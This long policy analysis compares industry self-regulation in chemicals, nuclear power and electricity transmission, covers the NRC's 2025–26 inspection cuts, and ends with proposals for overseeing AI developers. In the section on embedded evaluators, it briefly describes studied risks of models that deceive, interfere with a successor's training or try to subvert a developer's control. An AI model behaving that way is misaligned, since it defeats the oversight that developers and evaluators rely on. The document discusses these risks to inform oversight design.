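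Many chemical companies did not belong to the association, so researchers could compare members with non-members, which is impossible for the nuclear institute. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used federal records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those of similar-sized plants in the same line of business.

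For example, suppose similar plants release 100 units of pollution in a year and a member's plant releases 120, which is 20% worse than expected. The next year, similar plants release 90 and the member's plant releases 114. The member has cut its pollution by 5% but is now 27% worse than expected, so it could truthfully advertise its progress while falling further behind.

King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to join. They found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can benefit from the program's reputation without doing the work. The nuclear operators' inspections were meant to prevent this kind of free-riding.

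One objection is that companies that join may differ from others in ways the data do not capture. A heavily polluting company might join because it expects trouble with regulators, and might have improved even more slowly on its own. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in two studies published in 2013, using data from 1988 to 2001. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%, but *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* estimated that taking part cut the likelihood of accidents by about two-thirds.

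Companies may have followed the accident codes out of self-interest and neglected the pollution codes, which would explain these results. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, makes the news and can embarrass the whole industry, while a slightly higher level of routine pollution is easy to overlook. If this explanation is right, self-regulation without penalties can work for some hazards, and King and Lenox's result should not be generalized to all of them. The accident estimate depends on how well the researchers corrected for differences between companies that joined and those that did not, so it should be treated with caution. The association made outside certification compulsory after the period these studies cover.

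### Comparing the copies

| Body | Who checks members | Pressure on a weak member | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The American institute | Its staff and peers, about every two years | Grades, other chief executives, NEIL, the NRC | Large improvement, but the hole at Davis-Besse |
| WANO before 2011 | Its staff and peers, with a goal of at least every six years that some plants missed | Optional grades, shared figures | Better figures until the mid-2000s, then Fukushima |
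| WANO after its reforms | The same, every four years | Grades, reviews of head offices | All reactors report events; effect on accidents unknown |
| JANTI, 2005–12 | Peers | Little, with a weak regulator | Did not prevent Fukushima |
| JANSI, from 2012 | Its staff and peers | Chief executives' meetings, a new regulator | Hard to judge with most reactors shut |
| Transmission forum | Peers, for a week | Peers' criticism, with separate compulsory standards | No repeat of 2003; cause unclear |
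| Center for Offshore Safety | Outside auditors | A federal rule requiring audits | Effect on accidents unknown |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Mostly the companies themselves | Very little | Pollution no better than at non-members; probably fewer accidents |

The bodies with the least pressure on weak members have the worst records, but eight rows are far too few to show which kind of pressure matters most. Even five features that a body either has or lacks can combine in 32 ways. Two rows describe the same organization at different times, and some features tend to occur together. Japan, for instance, got a stronger institute and a stronger regulator in the same year. Only Responsible Care has a proper comparison group. The nuclear bodies also copied the same model and sometimes employed the same people, so their agreement that chief executives should face each other is not independent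 evidence that this works.

A single case can show that a condition is not enough to make self-regulation work. Universal membership was not enough for WANO, which included every nuclear operator in the world but could not get 21 stations reviewed on time. The oil companies put their safety center inside their lobbying group even though they had just seen one company's accident stop everyone's deepwater drilling. It is harder to tell whether a strong regulator is necessary, because nobody has yet combined the institute's frequent inspections, grades and meetings of chief executives with a weak regulator.

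## Inspection cuts and newcomers outside the institute, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 the United States has moved some way toward combining strong peer inspection with a less active regulator, an arrangement that has not been tested. The NRC is cutting its inspections of running plants and rewriting most of its rules, partly because it thinks the industry and the institute do their own checking well. Several companies that hope to build the next reactors have not joined the institute's programs. The NRC is still far stronger than Japan's regulator was before Fukushima, with inspectors at every plant and the power to shut any plant down.

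### Demand, Congress and the White House

The NRC shrank for much of the 2010s because an expected boom in new reactors didn't happen. Electricity demand later began rising faster than forecast, and data center operators were among the most eager customers. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 the NRC expected applications for 25 small or advanced reactors by 2029, and that venture capital investment in nuclear companies hit a record in 2025. Owners are also reopening closed plants, including the Three Mile Island reactor that the accident did not damage.

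Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with large majorities from both parties. The act required the NRC to look for ways to improve its inspections and to make avoiding unnecessary limits on nuclear energy part of its mission.

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, was much blunter. It accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" by trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks. It gave the agency 18 months, until late November 2026, to revise all its regulations. It also set deadlines for licensing decisions and called for a less burdensome Reactor Oversight Process and fewer staff outside reactor licensing. By July 2026 the NRC had started more than 25 sets of rule changes in response.

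The order also reverses a priority that dates from the accident. The Kemeny Commission criticized the NRC for being preoccupied with licensing, and the agency then turned its attention to plants already running. The commissioners have now told their staff to train regional inspectors for licensing work "as the agency's resource focus shifts from oversight to licensing" (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

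### What the NRC has adopted

On 25 March 2026 the commissioners voted to reduce the baseline inspections, which every plant gets regardless of performance. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the reduction at 38% of baseline hours. That figure also includes savings from 2025 and security cuts that the commissioners had not yet approved. One of the 2025 savings came from having inspectors check the minimum number of items a procedure allows, instead of a number nearer the middle of the range.

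The law firm Morgan Lewis describes each cut in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*. Engineering inspections, in which specialists check whether safety equipment would work when needed, had averaged 280 hours a year. The staff proposed one 175-hour inspection a year, but the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, urged the commissioners to hold it every three years, and they agreed. That averages about 58 hours a year, a cut of nearly 80%.

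The staff had also wanted to end the team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems, and cover the subject in smaller routine checks. The commissioners kept the inspection, but a team of two will now come every three years instead of a team of four every two years. The team will look only at the plant's corrective action program, the system in which plant workers record problems and track the repairs.

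Other areas will be cut less. Inspectors will do three of their emergency planning inspections every two years instead of annually, and radiation protection will go from seven inspection procedures to four. Resident inspectors will lose five procedures, though the most important parts will move into other procedures. These inspectors will also take on some work that regional specialists used to do.

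Earlier in 2026 the commissioners had also softened the action matrix, the NRC's table of responses. In the earlier backup generator example, a second White finding in the same cornerstone would now leave the plant in the second row instead of moving it to the third. If the company finds a White problem itself, the problem no longer counts in the table, although inspectors still follow it up. That second change is sensible because it gives companies a reason to look for problems.

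On 3 April the commissioners approved a new security inspection program that needs about half the resources of the old one, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). Two new inspections replace eight of the previous 11. Federal law requires a mock attack on each plant at least every three years. The NRC has been running these exercises, but after the current cycle it will instead watch one that the plant's operating company runs.

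New guidance on minor problems took effect on 18 May. In one example from Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a problem is minor if a company breaks a requirement but the safety system involved would still have worked without repairs or special measures. A minor problem is not an inspection finding and gets no color, but the company still has to fix it.

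The commissioners also now let staff make changes to the Reactor Oversight Process that used to require a vote. Staff must notify the commissioners, and a majority can decide to take the matter up. The NRC does not always publish those notices.

Rules take longer to change than inspections. In October the NRC finished a rule that *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. Companies applying for a commercial license can now use test data from demonstration reactors overseen by the Energy Department or the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department). They must still show that the commercial plant meets NRC requirements and explain how it differs from the demonstration reactor.

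On 12 November the NRC announced a narrower role for its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel of outside experts whose reservations the NRC's predecessor overrode in 1956 when it approved the reactor near Detroit. The committee has had to review every license application, and it will now concentrate on new designs and important safety questions. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the change takes effect 75 days after publication unless the agency receives significant objections. The earliest possible date is therefore late January 2027. The case for the change is fairly good. Longstreth and colleagues cite the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that favors nuclear power, which found through interviews that the committee's reviews of new designs were valuable but its reviews of familiar designs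 were slow and generally not useful.

### What the NRC has only proposed

The largest proposal, from 1 July 2026, runs to about 550 pages and covers licensing, oversight and the choice of sites. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that it could save the NRC and the industry up to $1.86 billion. License renewals would last 40 years instead of 20. Operators could make more changes to their plants and their methods of safety analysis without asking the NRC first.

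The proposal would also change emergency planning, which caused so much trouble at Shoreham and Seabrook. Any type of reactor could have an emergency zone based on its own design and risks instead of a standard one (NRC, 2026). A small reactor that could not harm people miles away might need a much smaller zone. Comments closed on 31 August. *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (Marlin, 2026), a post on the NukeWorker forum, gives December as the expected date for a final rule.

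A separate proposal from the same day would drop the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable". Suppose a repair would give a worker 1 rem, well below the annual limit of 5, and cheap temporary shielding would halve the dose. The plant should use the shielding under the principle, but would not have to if only the limit applied.

The principle rests on the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Experts disagree about whether this is true at very low doses. The proposal would keep the existing limits, even though they rest on the same assumption. Nieh argues that designers of new reactors face "a moving target" because nobody can tell them how much shielding is reasonable, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). He does not expect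 much to change at existing plants, which have long-established procedures for limiting doses. Those plants have already cut workers' doses, so he may well be right about them, at least for a while.

The NRC proposed new security rules on 23 June. On 11 September it announced a further overhaul of licensing and oversight rules for existing plants and new applicants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

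### Which changes touch the reforms after the accident

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Connection with Three Mile Island |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two resident inspectors per site | Kept at existing plants, undecided for new designs | A reform that followed the accident |
| Less frequent emergency planning inspections | Approved 25 March | They check compliance with a 1980 rule |
| Narrower inspections of crews' continuing training | Approved 25 March | They check a reform that followed the accident |
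| More flexible emergency planning zones | Proposed 1 July | Would change the 1980 rule |
| Fewer engineering inspections, new screening of minor problems | Approved 25 March; screening in force since 18 May | Part of the Reactor Oversight Process of 2000 |
| Lighter security inspections | Approved 3 April | None |
| Narrower advisory committee reviews | Announced 12 November, not yet in force | The committee dates back to 1947 |
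| End of the radiation-dose principle | Proposed 1 July | The principle dates from 1972 |

The NRC has kept all the main reforms that followed the accident, but it is checking compliance with some of them less often and proposing to loosen one. It has moved fastest on inspections, which it can change by an internal decision. Most changes that require a formal rule are still unfinished.

### The NRC's reasons and the objections

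The NRC mainly argues that plants have improved a great deal since 2000, and that some inspections take a lot of time and find very little. Unnecessary inspections also cost the companies money. At an NRC conference in March, Nieh said that after he left the agency's staff to join Southern Nuclear, an operator, he found almost $1 million of work on the maintenance schedule that was there only to answer questions from inspectors, who had not identified any violation. The company could have spent that money on safety equipment.

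Commissioner Matthew Marzano approved most of the changes but made the best case against going too far. He points out in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (Marzano, 2026) that engineering inspections produce mostly trivial findings because they look for equipment that is close to failing rather than already broken. A low count of serious findings does not make them useless. Recent inspections had found poor maintenance, inadequate testing and weak programs for managing aging equipment. The clogged sump and the thinning reactor head at Davis-Besse were faults of this kind, since neither mattered until something else went wrong.

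The longer gap between visits could leave more faults undetected. Suppose a team has an even chance of spotting a particular hidden fault on each visit, and nobody else is likely to notice it. The fault has a 1 in 8 chance of surviving three years of annual visits, but a 1 in 2 chance if the team visits only once in that time.

Marzano also warned that a good safety culture "can rapidly decline" and that several simultaneous changes could leave the NRC reacting to trouble instead of anticipating it. He worried about overloading resident inspectors, who are taking on specialist work while the specialists who support them move elsewhere. His colleagues adopted several of his proposals, including the smaller team inspection and extra training for residents, but not his position on annual engineering inspections.

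Other critics are more worried about the agency's independence. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat who supports nuclear power, objected to the firing of Commissioner Christopher Hanson and to the presence of staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team. At the March conference, Nieh responded to such concerns by saying that working with the rest of the government toward more energy is "not pressure. That's purpose." The Nuclear Innovation Alliance welcomes much of the summer's work in its *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, but asks the NRC to publish the commissioners' votes and check how all the new rules would work together. Longstreth and colleagues also favor reform but fear overcorrection. They argue that if the public stopped trusting the NRC, it could also stop supporting new reactors.

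The NRC's case for cutting inspections is strongest where inspectors were duplicating each other's work or rereading paperwork. It is weakest on engineering, where the agency's own staff thought an annual visit was worth keeping even though they had good reason to look for savings.

### The startups and the institute

The Energy Department has a pilot program for new reactor designs and aims to have three of them sustain a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. Camacho reported in April that only one of the nine companies taking part, Natura Resources, had joined the institute's program for reactor suppliers. The supplier program had 11 members, including established manufacturers such as Westinghouse and newer companies such as TerraPower and X-energy.

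Camacho asked all nine companies about their plans. Oklo hoped to join the supplier program as early as this year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might take part in the institute's programs but made no commitment. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without answering the question, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply.

Aalo gave the fullest explanation. Its adviser Jimmy Glotfelty said that the institute's methods would need careful adaptation for smaller reactors, and that it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors. In the meantime, Aalo would use the institute's best practices. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, said that startups question any expense that does not directly help them make money, and that most have never run a reactor, so they have not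 seen the benefits of the institute's advice.

It would also pay off less for them. At $30 per megawatt-hour, a 10-megawatt reactor loses $7,200 for each day it is shut, a hundredth of what a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses. The law on shared liability adds to this difference, because microreactors are too small to owe retrospective premiums after someone else's accident.

Such a company could still lose a lot from an accident elsewhere, since it needs investors and towns willing to accept a reactor. But a startup that is running out of money may reasonably worry more about delays than about a rare accident. The established operators are in a worse position, because an accident at a startup's reactor could close their plants or bring new rules, and they cannot make the startup let their inspectors in.

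The institute's Jeff Place made a similar point to Camacho, saying that the whole industry is at risk if the nuclear community does not come together. He said the institute had signed confidentiality agreements with another seven companies and begun talking to five more. Together with its existing suppliers, he said, these were most of the leading companies in new nuclear power. The institute has invited newcomers to join a committee that advises it on how to support them. Some startups plan to run their own reactors and want the institute's help with training, which utilities have traditionally handled. Insurance may lead others to work with the institute, because insurers consult its standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

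The figure of one in nine is less worrying than it sounds, because the supplier program is for companies that design and sell reactors, and many of the new designs exist only on paper. Nobody knows yet whether these companies will refuse to join once they have an NRC license and a commercial reactor to run. The October rule on test data could help companies in the pilot program reach that point sooner.

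### The circular argument for fewer inspections

Nieh has been open about relying on the institute. At the March conference, he told its president, Robert Willard, that the operators' high performance and the institute's work made him confident in the changes, according to the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026). Nieh told Camacho that the institute's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

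But the institute's influence depends partly on the NRC. At Peach Bottom, peer pressure failed until the NRC shut the plant. If companies follow the institute's advice partly because they fear the NRC, their good behavior is a poor reason for the NRC to inspect less. The record that Nieh cites comes from years when the NRC was inspecting more, so it cannot show how the same companies would behave with fewer inspections.

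The circle may be harmless. Philadelphia Electric feared a long shutdown, and the NRC can still order one. The NRC learned about the sleeping crews from a tip, and tips do not depend on inspection hours. The late 1990s also offer an encouraging precedent, since the NRC became more lenient then and scrams kept falling for most of the following decade.

But how well a threat deters also depends on the chance of getting caught. In the earlier example, if inspectors found the shortcut half the time, the penalty had to exceed $16 million to deter it. If the chance of discovery fell by 38%, in line with inspection hours, the penalty would have to exceed about $26 million. A long shutdown costs far more than either figure, but the NRC rarely imposes one. So the cuts are more likely to matter for everyday carelessness, such as a postponed repair or a badly run test, than for a scandal like Peach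 Bottom.

Davis-Besse is a less encouraging precedent. The NRC inspected the plant less because it trusted the company, and the institute did not make up for the lighter inspections. The institute may not do so this time either, because it also gives strong plants only routine contact. A plant with a good reputation could therefore get less attention from both organizations.

Maria Korsnick, who heads the industry's lobbying group, said at the conference that operators were considering more self-assessment in areas where the NRC does less. Willard said the institute tells the NRC much more about how it views plants than it did 13 years ago. He also praised the NRC's new direction, but said the institute believes in "a strong, independent regulator" because its members benefit from one.

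The circular dependence between the NRC and the institute is already a practical problem for startups. Aalo wants to see the NRC's plans for microreactors before it commits to the institute. The NRC is still working out those plans and has suggested that the new designs may not need resident inspectors. At existing plants, the agency can point to decades of good performance and regular visits from the institute, but it has neither for a company that has never run a reactor.

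### How anyone could tell

The NRC plans to finish an assessment of the combined changes in December 2028, and will then consider whether its agreement with the institute needs updating. That is rather early, because the first round of three-yearly inspections will not be complete until December 2029 and some plants will not yet have had all of theirs. Marzano wanted a second assessment when that round is complete, but the commissioners' decision does not require one.

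The usual figures will be little help in judging safety. Inspection findings should fall whatever happens to safety, because inspectors are looking less and recording fewer minor problems. Plant ratings will look better for the same reason, and because the action matrix is more forgiving. Scrams are a fairer measure, but a change in their rate could take years to detect. At the recent rate of about 0.3 per reactor a year, 95 reactors would have around 85 scrams in three years. A 20% increase would bring that to about 103, and the difference could still be due to chance.

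It would be more useful to know how long each serious fault existed before anyone found it, and who found it. If faults start lasting longer, or more are discovered only when a pump fails to start, the cuts have probably gone too far. If companies find them just as quickly on their own, Nieh was right. The three-year schedule provides a rough experiment, because some plants will wait longer than others for their first engineering inspection. If the NRC chose the order at random, it could compare the faults at plants inspected in the first year with those at plants inspected in the third. It could also give a few randomly chosen plants the old 280 hours a year and see what the shorter visits miss.

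Testing the circular argument itself would require the institute's confidential evaluations. Its evaluators mark findings that repeat earlier ones, as they did at Peach Bottom. If operators obey the institute partly out of fear of the NRC, repeated findings should become more common across the industry as that fear fades, but not if professional pride is enough to keep operators in line. NRC inspectors can read the evaluations at the plants, so the agency could count repeated findings without publishing anything about a particular company.

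The commissioners have told their staff they can expand inspections again if safety declines significantly. Expanding them would take a while, because by then many of the regional inspectors may be licensing new reactors.

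## Industry bodies and proposals for overseeing AI developers, 2023 to 2026

AI developers have no equivalent of the NRC or the institute. As of December 2026, most of the largest belong to a trade body that passes on warnings, two have agreements that let outside evaluators work inside the company, and six have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. There are also several proposals for stronger oversight. These arrangements differ mainly in who can inspect a company, who sees the results, and what happens if the results are bad.

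### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its members pay for it, and the founders and several philanthropists also put more than $10 million into a fund for outside safety research. By April 2026 every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI was a member, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026).

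In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that could make a model unsafe, threats such as break-ins, and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. This is the closest thing the AI industry has to the institute's event database, but sharing is voluntary. Nuclear operators have to report events to the institute, and its evaluators check whether other plants acted on the lessons. An AI company could share a warning like the one from Davis-Besse, but the forum has no evaluators to check whether other companies acted on it.

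Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, correctly writes that the forum lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, but the institute lacks them too. Unlike the institute, the forum has no inspections or grades, no insurer that takes grades into account, and no regulator that can shut a member down.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually got access to a model shortly before its release. When METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI let it read the model's unedited reasoning. But METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

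Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is not enough. A model that works against its developer could do damage inside the company long before release, for instance by interfering with its successor's training. Apollo cites a recent incident that arose much earlier in development and involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Much of the risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which someone testing only the final version can't see. Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with working access inside an AI company, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the argument is good, and the NRC learned something similar in 1979, after years of concentrating on designs and neglecting how companies ran their plants.

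On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six people, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic compared the team to the examiners that regulators station at large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

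Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The redaction terms were much broader this time. METR discloses that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

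Anthropic explained that it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, but it marks a large difference from nuclear power, where the institute exists partly to tell every operator what the best ones do. An AI company competes on its best methods, and sharing some of the evidence about its risks would reveal them.

METR also used its access to question Anthropic's judgment. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but said the models could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. Readers therefore learned about a possible problem at a named company, a finding the institute would have kept confidential.

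OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with an agreed scope: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them. The team will look at whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can bring them out, whether they happen when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception.

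The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had already asked for time to fix problems before publication in September. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could use, but harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning.

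NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had offered. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to start the program, but he also concluded that it fell short of Altman's pledge of 12 September.

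The terms compare with those of nuclear inspectors as follows:

| Inspector | Access | Who sees the findings | What the company can hold back | What can follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NRC resident inspector | Permanent office at the plant, with access guaranteed by an NRC rule | The public, except for sensitive material such as security details | The NRC decides what to withhold | Extra inspections, fines or a shutdown |
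| Institute evaluator | Two weeks for a full evaluation, with monthly data between visits | The company's executives, and NRC inspectors who read the report at the plant | The whole report, from the public | Pressure from other chief executives, higher NEIL premiums |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | The public, after redactions | Preset categories under the October terms, any non-public information in the November assessment | Bad publicity |
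| OpenAI's assessors | Limited to an agreed scope, such as six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo | The public, after redactions | Confidential information, and it can request a delay | Bad publicity |

Embedded evaluators are more useful than their critics suggest, because they stay longer than an institute team and tell the public far more. But they can't make a company act. A resident inspector can't personally close a reactor either, but the NRC can, and the plant's managers know it. Embedded evaluators work at the company's invitation, which it could decide not to renew.

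They also do not create the kind of peer pressure that the institute creates by ranking chief executives in front of one another. OpenAI's executives can read METR's published report on Anthropic, but METR has not graded the two companies on a common scale, and the details that one company would need to criticize the other's methods are mostly redacted.

Money is less of a problem than it might seem. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations spends about $110 million a year, but it employs 300 people and covers every commercial reactor site in the United States.

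### The proposals for a FINRA for AI

Several of the 2026 proposals borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US securities dealers. Like NERC in the power industry, FINRA is a self-regulatory organization supervised by a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Every dealer has to join. FINRA can fine, suspend or permanently bar a firm, and the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. It has more than 3,000 member firms and an annual budget of $1.3 billion, funded by industry fees.

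In April, Thomas proposed that Congress turn the Frontier Model Forum into a body of this kind. Thomas argues that a company that spends longer testing a model releases it later and may lose customers, so each company has a reason to test less than it would if its rivals had to test as much. Under the proposal, if a model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, for example, its developer would have to run further safety tests before releasing it. If the developer skipped them, the body could suspend the model and fine the company. If the body did nothing, the supervising agency could act itself.

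Google published a white paper in June that adopted the FINRA structure. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a similar standards body, and told *Axios* that he wanted it working by the end of the year. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe the plan in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, and testers would look for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

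Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a FINRA-style regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it.

Recent government restrictions on AI models prompted this interest. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable a newly released model, Fable 5, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Like William Lee, who complained in 1980 about unpredictable orders from the NRC, AI companies now had reason to prefer rules they could help write.

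### How these designs differ from the institute

No law makes an operator join the institute, although insurance and training rules make it inconvenient to stay out. Thomas would have Congress require membership in an AI body for any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Only a handful of models exceeded that threshold in July. A compulsory body would not have had to persuade xAI to join, as the institute has had to do with reactor startups one at a time.

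The supervising agency would have to approve every rule. It could also ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas wants this power because a body might otherwise write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop.

The institute's standards do not need the NRC's approval, and they often go beyond what the NRC requires. Operators can tolerate demanding standards partly because it is not illegal to fall short of them. If missing any standard carried a legal penalty, companies would have more reason to lobby for weak standards and dispute each finding. A FINRA for AI would therefore probably be better than the institute at enforcing a minimum but worse at getting good companies to improve.

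In the power industry, NERC handles minimum standards and a separate body, the transmission forum, works on improvement. The AI proposals mostly cover minimum standards. The part of Thomas's proposal closest to the forum's work is a standing committee of safety officers from all the developers, who could warn the proposed body's board directly about new risks.

The boards would differ too. Other operators' chief executives hold most of the seats on the institute's board, whereas FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, so the industry governors need at least two public votes for a majority. In April Thomas wanted to give each AI company a seat, but by July preferred that the companies elect fewer representatives and that independent governors outnumber those representatives by two or three.

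A weakness of Thomas's proposal is that the industry governors could block any candidate for independent governor. Each candidate would need majority support from the sitting independent governors and, separately, from the industry governors, so on a board like FINRA's, five of the 10 industry governors would be enough to block one. Thomas expects this to produce governors whom the industry respects, but it could also favor candidates who seem unlikely to challenge the industry.

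Thomas suggests paying a good AI engineer about $1 million a year, so 100 of them would cost nearly as much as the whole institute. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund these salaries, so that no single developer could threaten the budget.

### What the White House did

No FINRA-style regulator for AI existed by early December 2026. Instead, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess whether they work, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open turning these steps into law later, but for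 now the United States was sticking with self-regulation, as Duball put it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Under the voluntary accord on AI standards between Trump and AI leaders, each company hires its own auditor, who reports on that company alone, and no company gets to inspect another. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but that would be a fairer description of the institute than of the accord.

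*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies and a White House task force agreed on in December. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards, and there is no deadline for the auditors to complete their work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He previously supervised FINRA as chair of the SEC.

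### Who should pay the inspectors

In an article the Council on Foreign Relations published in July, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that a FINRA-style body could work but find that much of its design is missing. They compare industry-funded evaluators to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. A majority of public governors may not prevent this, because those governors can develop their own conflicts of interest. Nguyen and colleagues would keep industry money away from the people who define what counts as safe and spend it on shared testing tools instead.

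The institute partly answers this objection, because its members fund it entirely and it still gave Peach Bottom the lowest possible rating twice. But unlike a company unhappy with its credit rating, a plant operator could not switch to a more lenient rater. The White House accord is closer to the credit rating model, since each AI company picks its own auditor.

Their other objections are less about money. A body that tested every unreleased model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, and some of its findings would be national security secrets, which FINRA has never had to handle. Experts also have no settled way to measure how dangerous a model is. They propose certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead, because a test result covers one model at one time and companies change their models constantly. The institute works similarly, judging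 how people run a plant and leaving the reactor's design mostly to the NRC.

### Government examiners

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to inspect developers from the start. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a standing team at each large developer, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. The proposal would cover companies that have trained or begun to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that spend at least $100 million a year on training.

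Examiners would ask whether a company follows its own published safety framework, and whether that framework is good enough. A company could fully comply with a weak framework, much as nuclear operators before 1979 mistook compliance for safety. Private verifiers might eventually help check compliance, but only the government would judge whether a framework is good enough and impose penalties. The government could also order a company to stop developing or using a dangerous model, though the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Developers would report confidentially every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated.

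ARI would require the government to keep doing a share of the examinations in every area, however good the private verifiers became. The NRC is now cutting its own inspections partly because it trusts the institute's, and a rule like ARI's would limit how far an AI regulator could cut its own examinations in reliance on private ones.

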